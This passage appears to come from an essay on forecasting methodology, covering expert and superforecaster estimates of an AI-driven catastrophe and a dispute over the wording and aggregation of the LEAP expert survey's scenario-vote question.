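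Wave 9 also asked a question that may be possible to score much sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. This time the superforecasters were slightly more worried. Both groups thought that if such an event happened, there was a one-in-four chance it would happen by 2031, so the overall chance by then is about 16% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These forecasts are so close that the result will hardly help an organiser choose between the groups, though it could help her choose between individuals.

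Combining the conditional forecasts into one estimate of risk requires a probability for each scenario. If we leave out LEAP's moderate scenario, the risk of catastrophe by 2100 would be about 2.4% with a 5% chance of rapid progress and a 95% chance of slow progress, and about 6% with a 50% chance of each. LEAP's first wave doesn't provide these probabilities, because its 23% figure for rapid progress is an expected share of votes, not a probability.

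### A question that weights can't repair

The vote question was another substitute for an outcome, and it led to two disputes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, first objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose a scenario in which progress nearly stops, and Bouchard thought this might raise all their forecasts.

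Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied in a personal capacity that the question asked which scenario would match reality best, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow. Murphy said that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Another commenter, Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, pointed out that the average expert's figure for slow progress was 28%, which didn't suggest that most respondents found the slow scenario an implausibly high minimum.

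Bouchard answered that nobody can measure the effect of a wording from the answers to that wording alone. The effect can be very large. In an earlier survey by the institute, members of the public who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. When others answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. AI experts may be less easily swayed, and Murphy said that the institute was testing for such effects in LEAP. If the three scenarios did push everyone's answers upward by a similar amount, no weighting would remove the error.

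The second dispute was about the institute's original description of the vote shares as probabilities. Murphy defended this description before the institute corrected it, arguing that a forecast of the panel's later judgment could stand in for the missing outcome and so let the institute reward accurate answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that respondents probably misread the question too, because it was long and complicated.

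Suppose an expert is asked what share of a panel will vote "rapid". She sees a 40% chance that progress will be rapid, and expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it is and 10% if it isn't. If she misreads the question as asking for the probability of rapid progress, she will answer 40%. If she gives the average share she expects, she will answer 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42%, which is the best answer if the organiser penalises squared errors. If she gives the most likely share, she will answer 10%.

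Three experts with exactly this belief could therefore answer 40%, 42% and 10%. Their equally weighted mean is 31%, which is neither the probability of rapid progress nor the expected share of votes. Giving more weight to the expert with the best track record moves the mean towards that expert's answer, but the organiser still doesn't know which question the expert was answering. The institute's corrected wording describes what it asked, but not how each respondent understood the question. To find out, the institute would have to ask again, perhaps with separate questions about the expected share of votes and the chance that "rapid" will receive the most.
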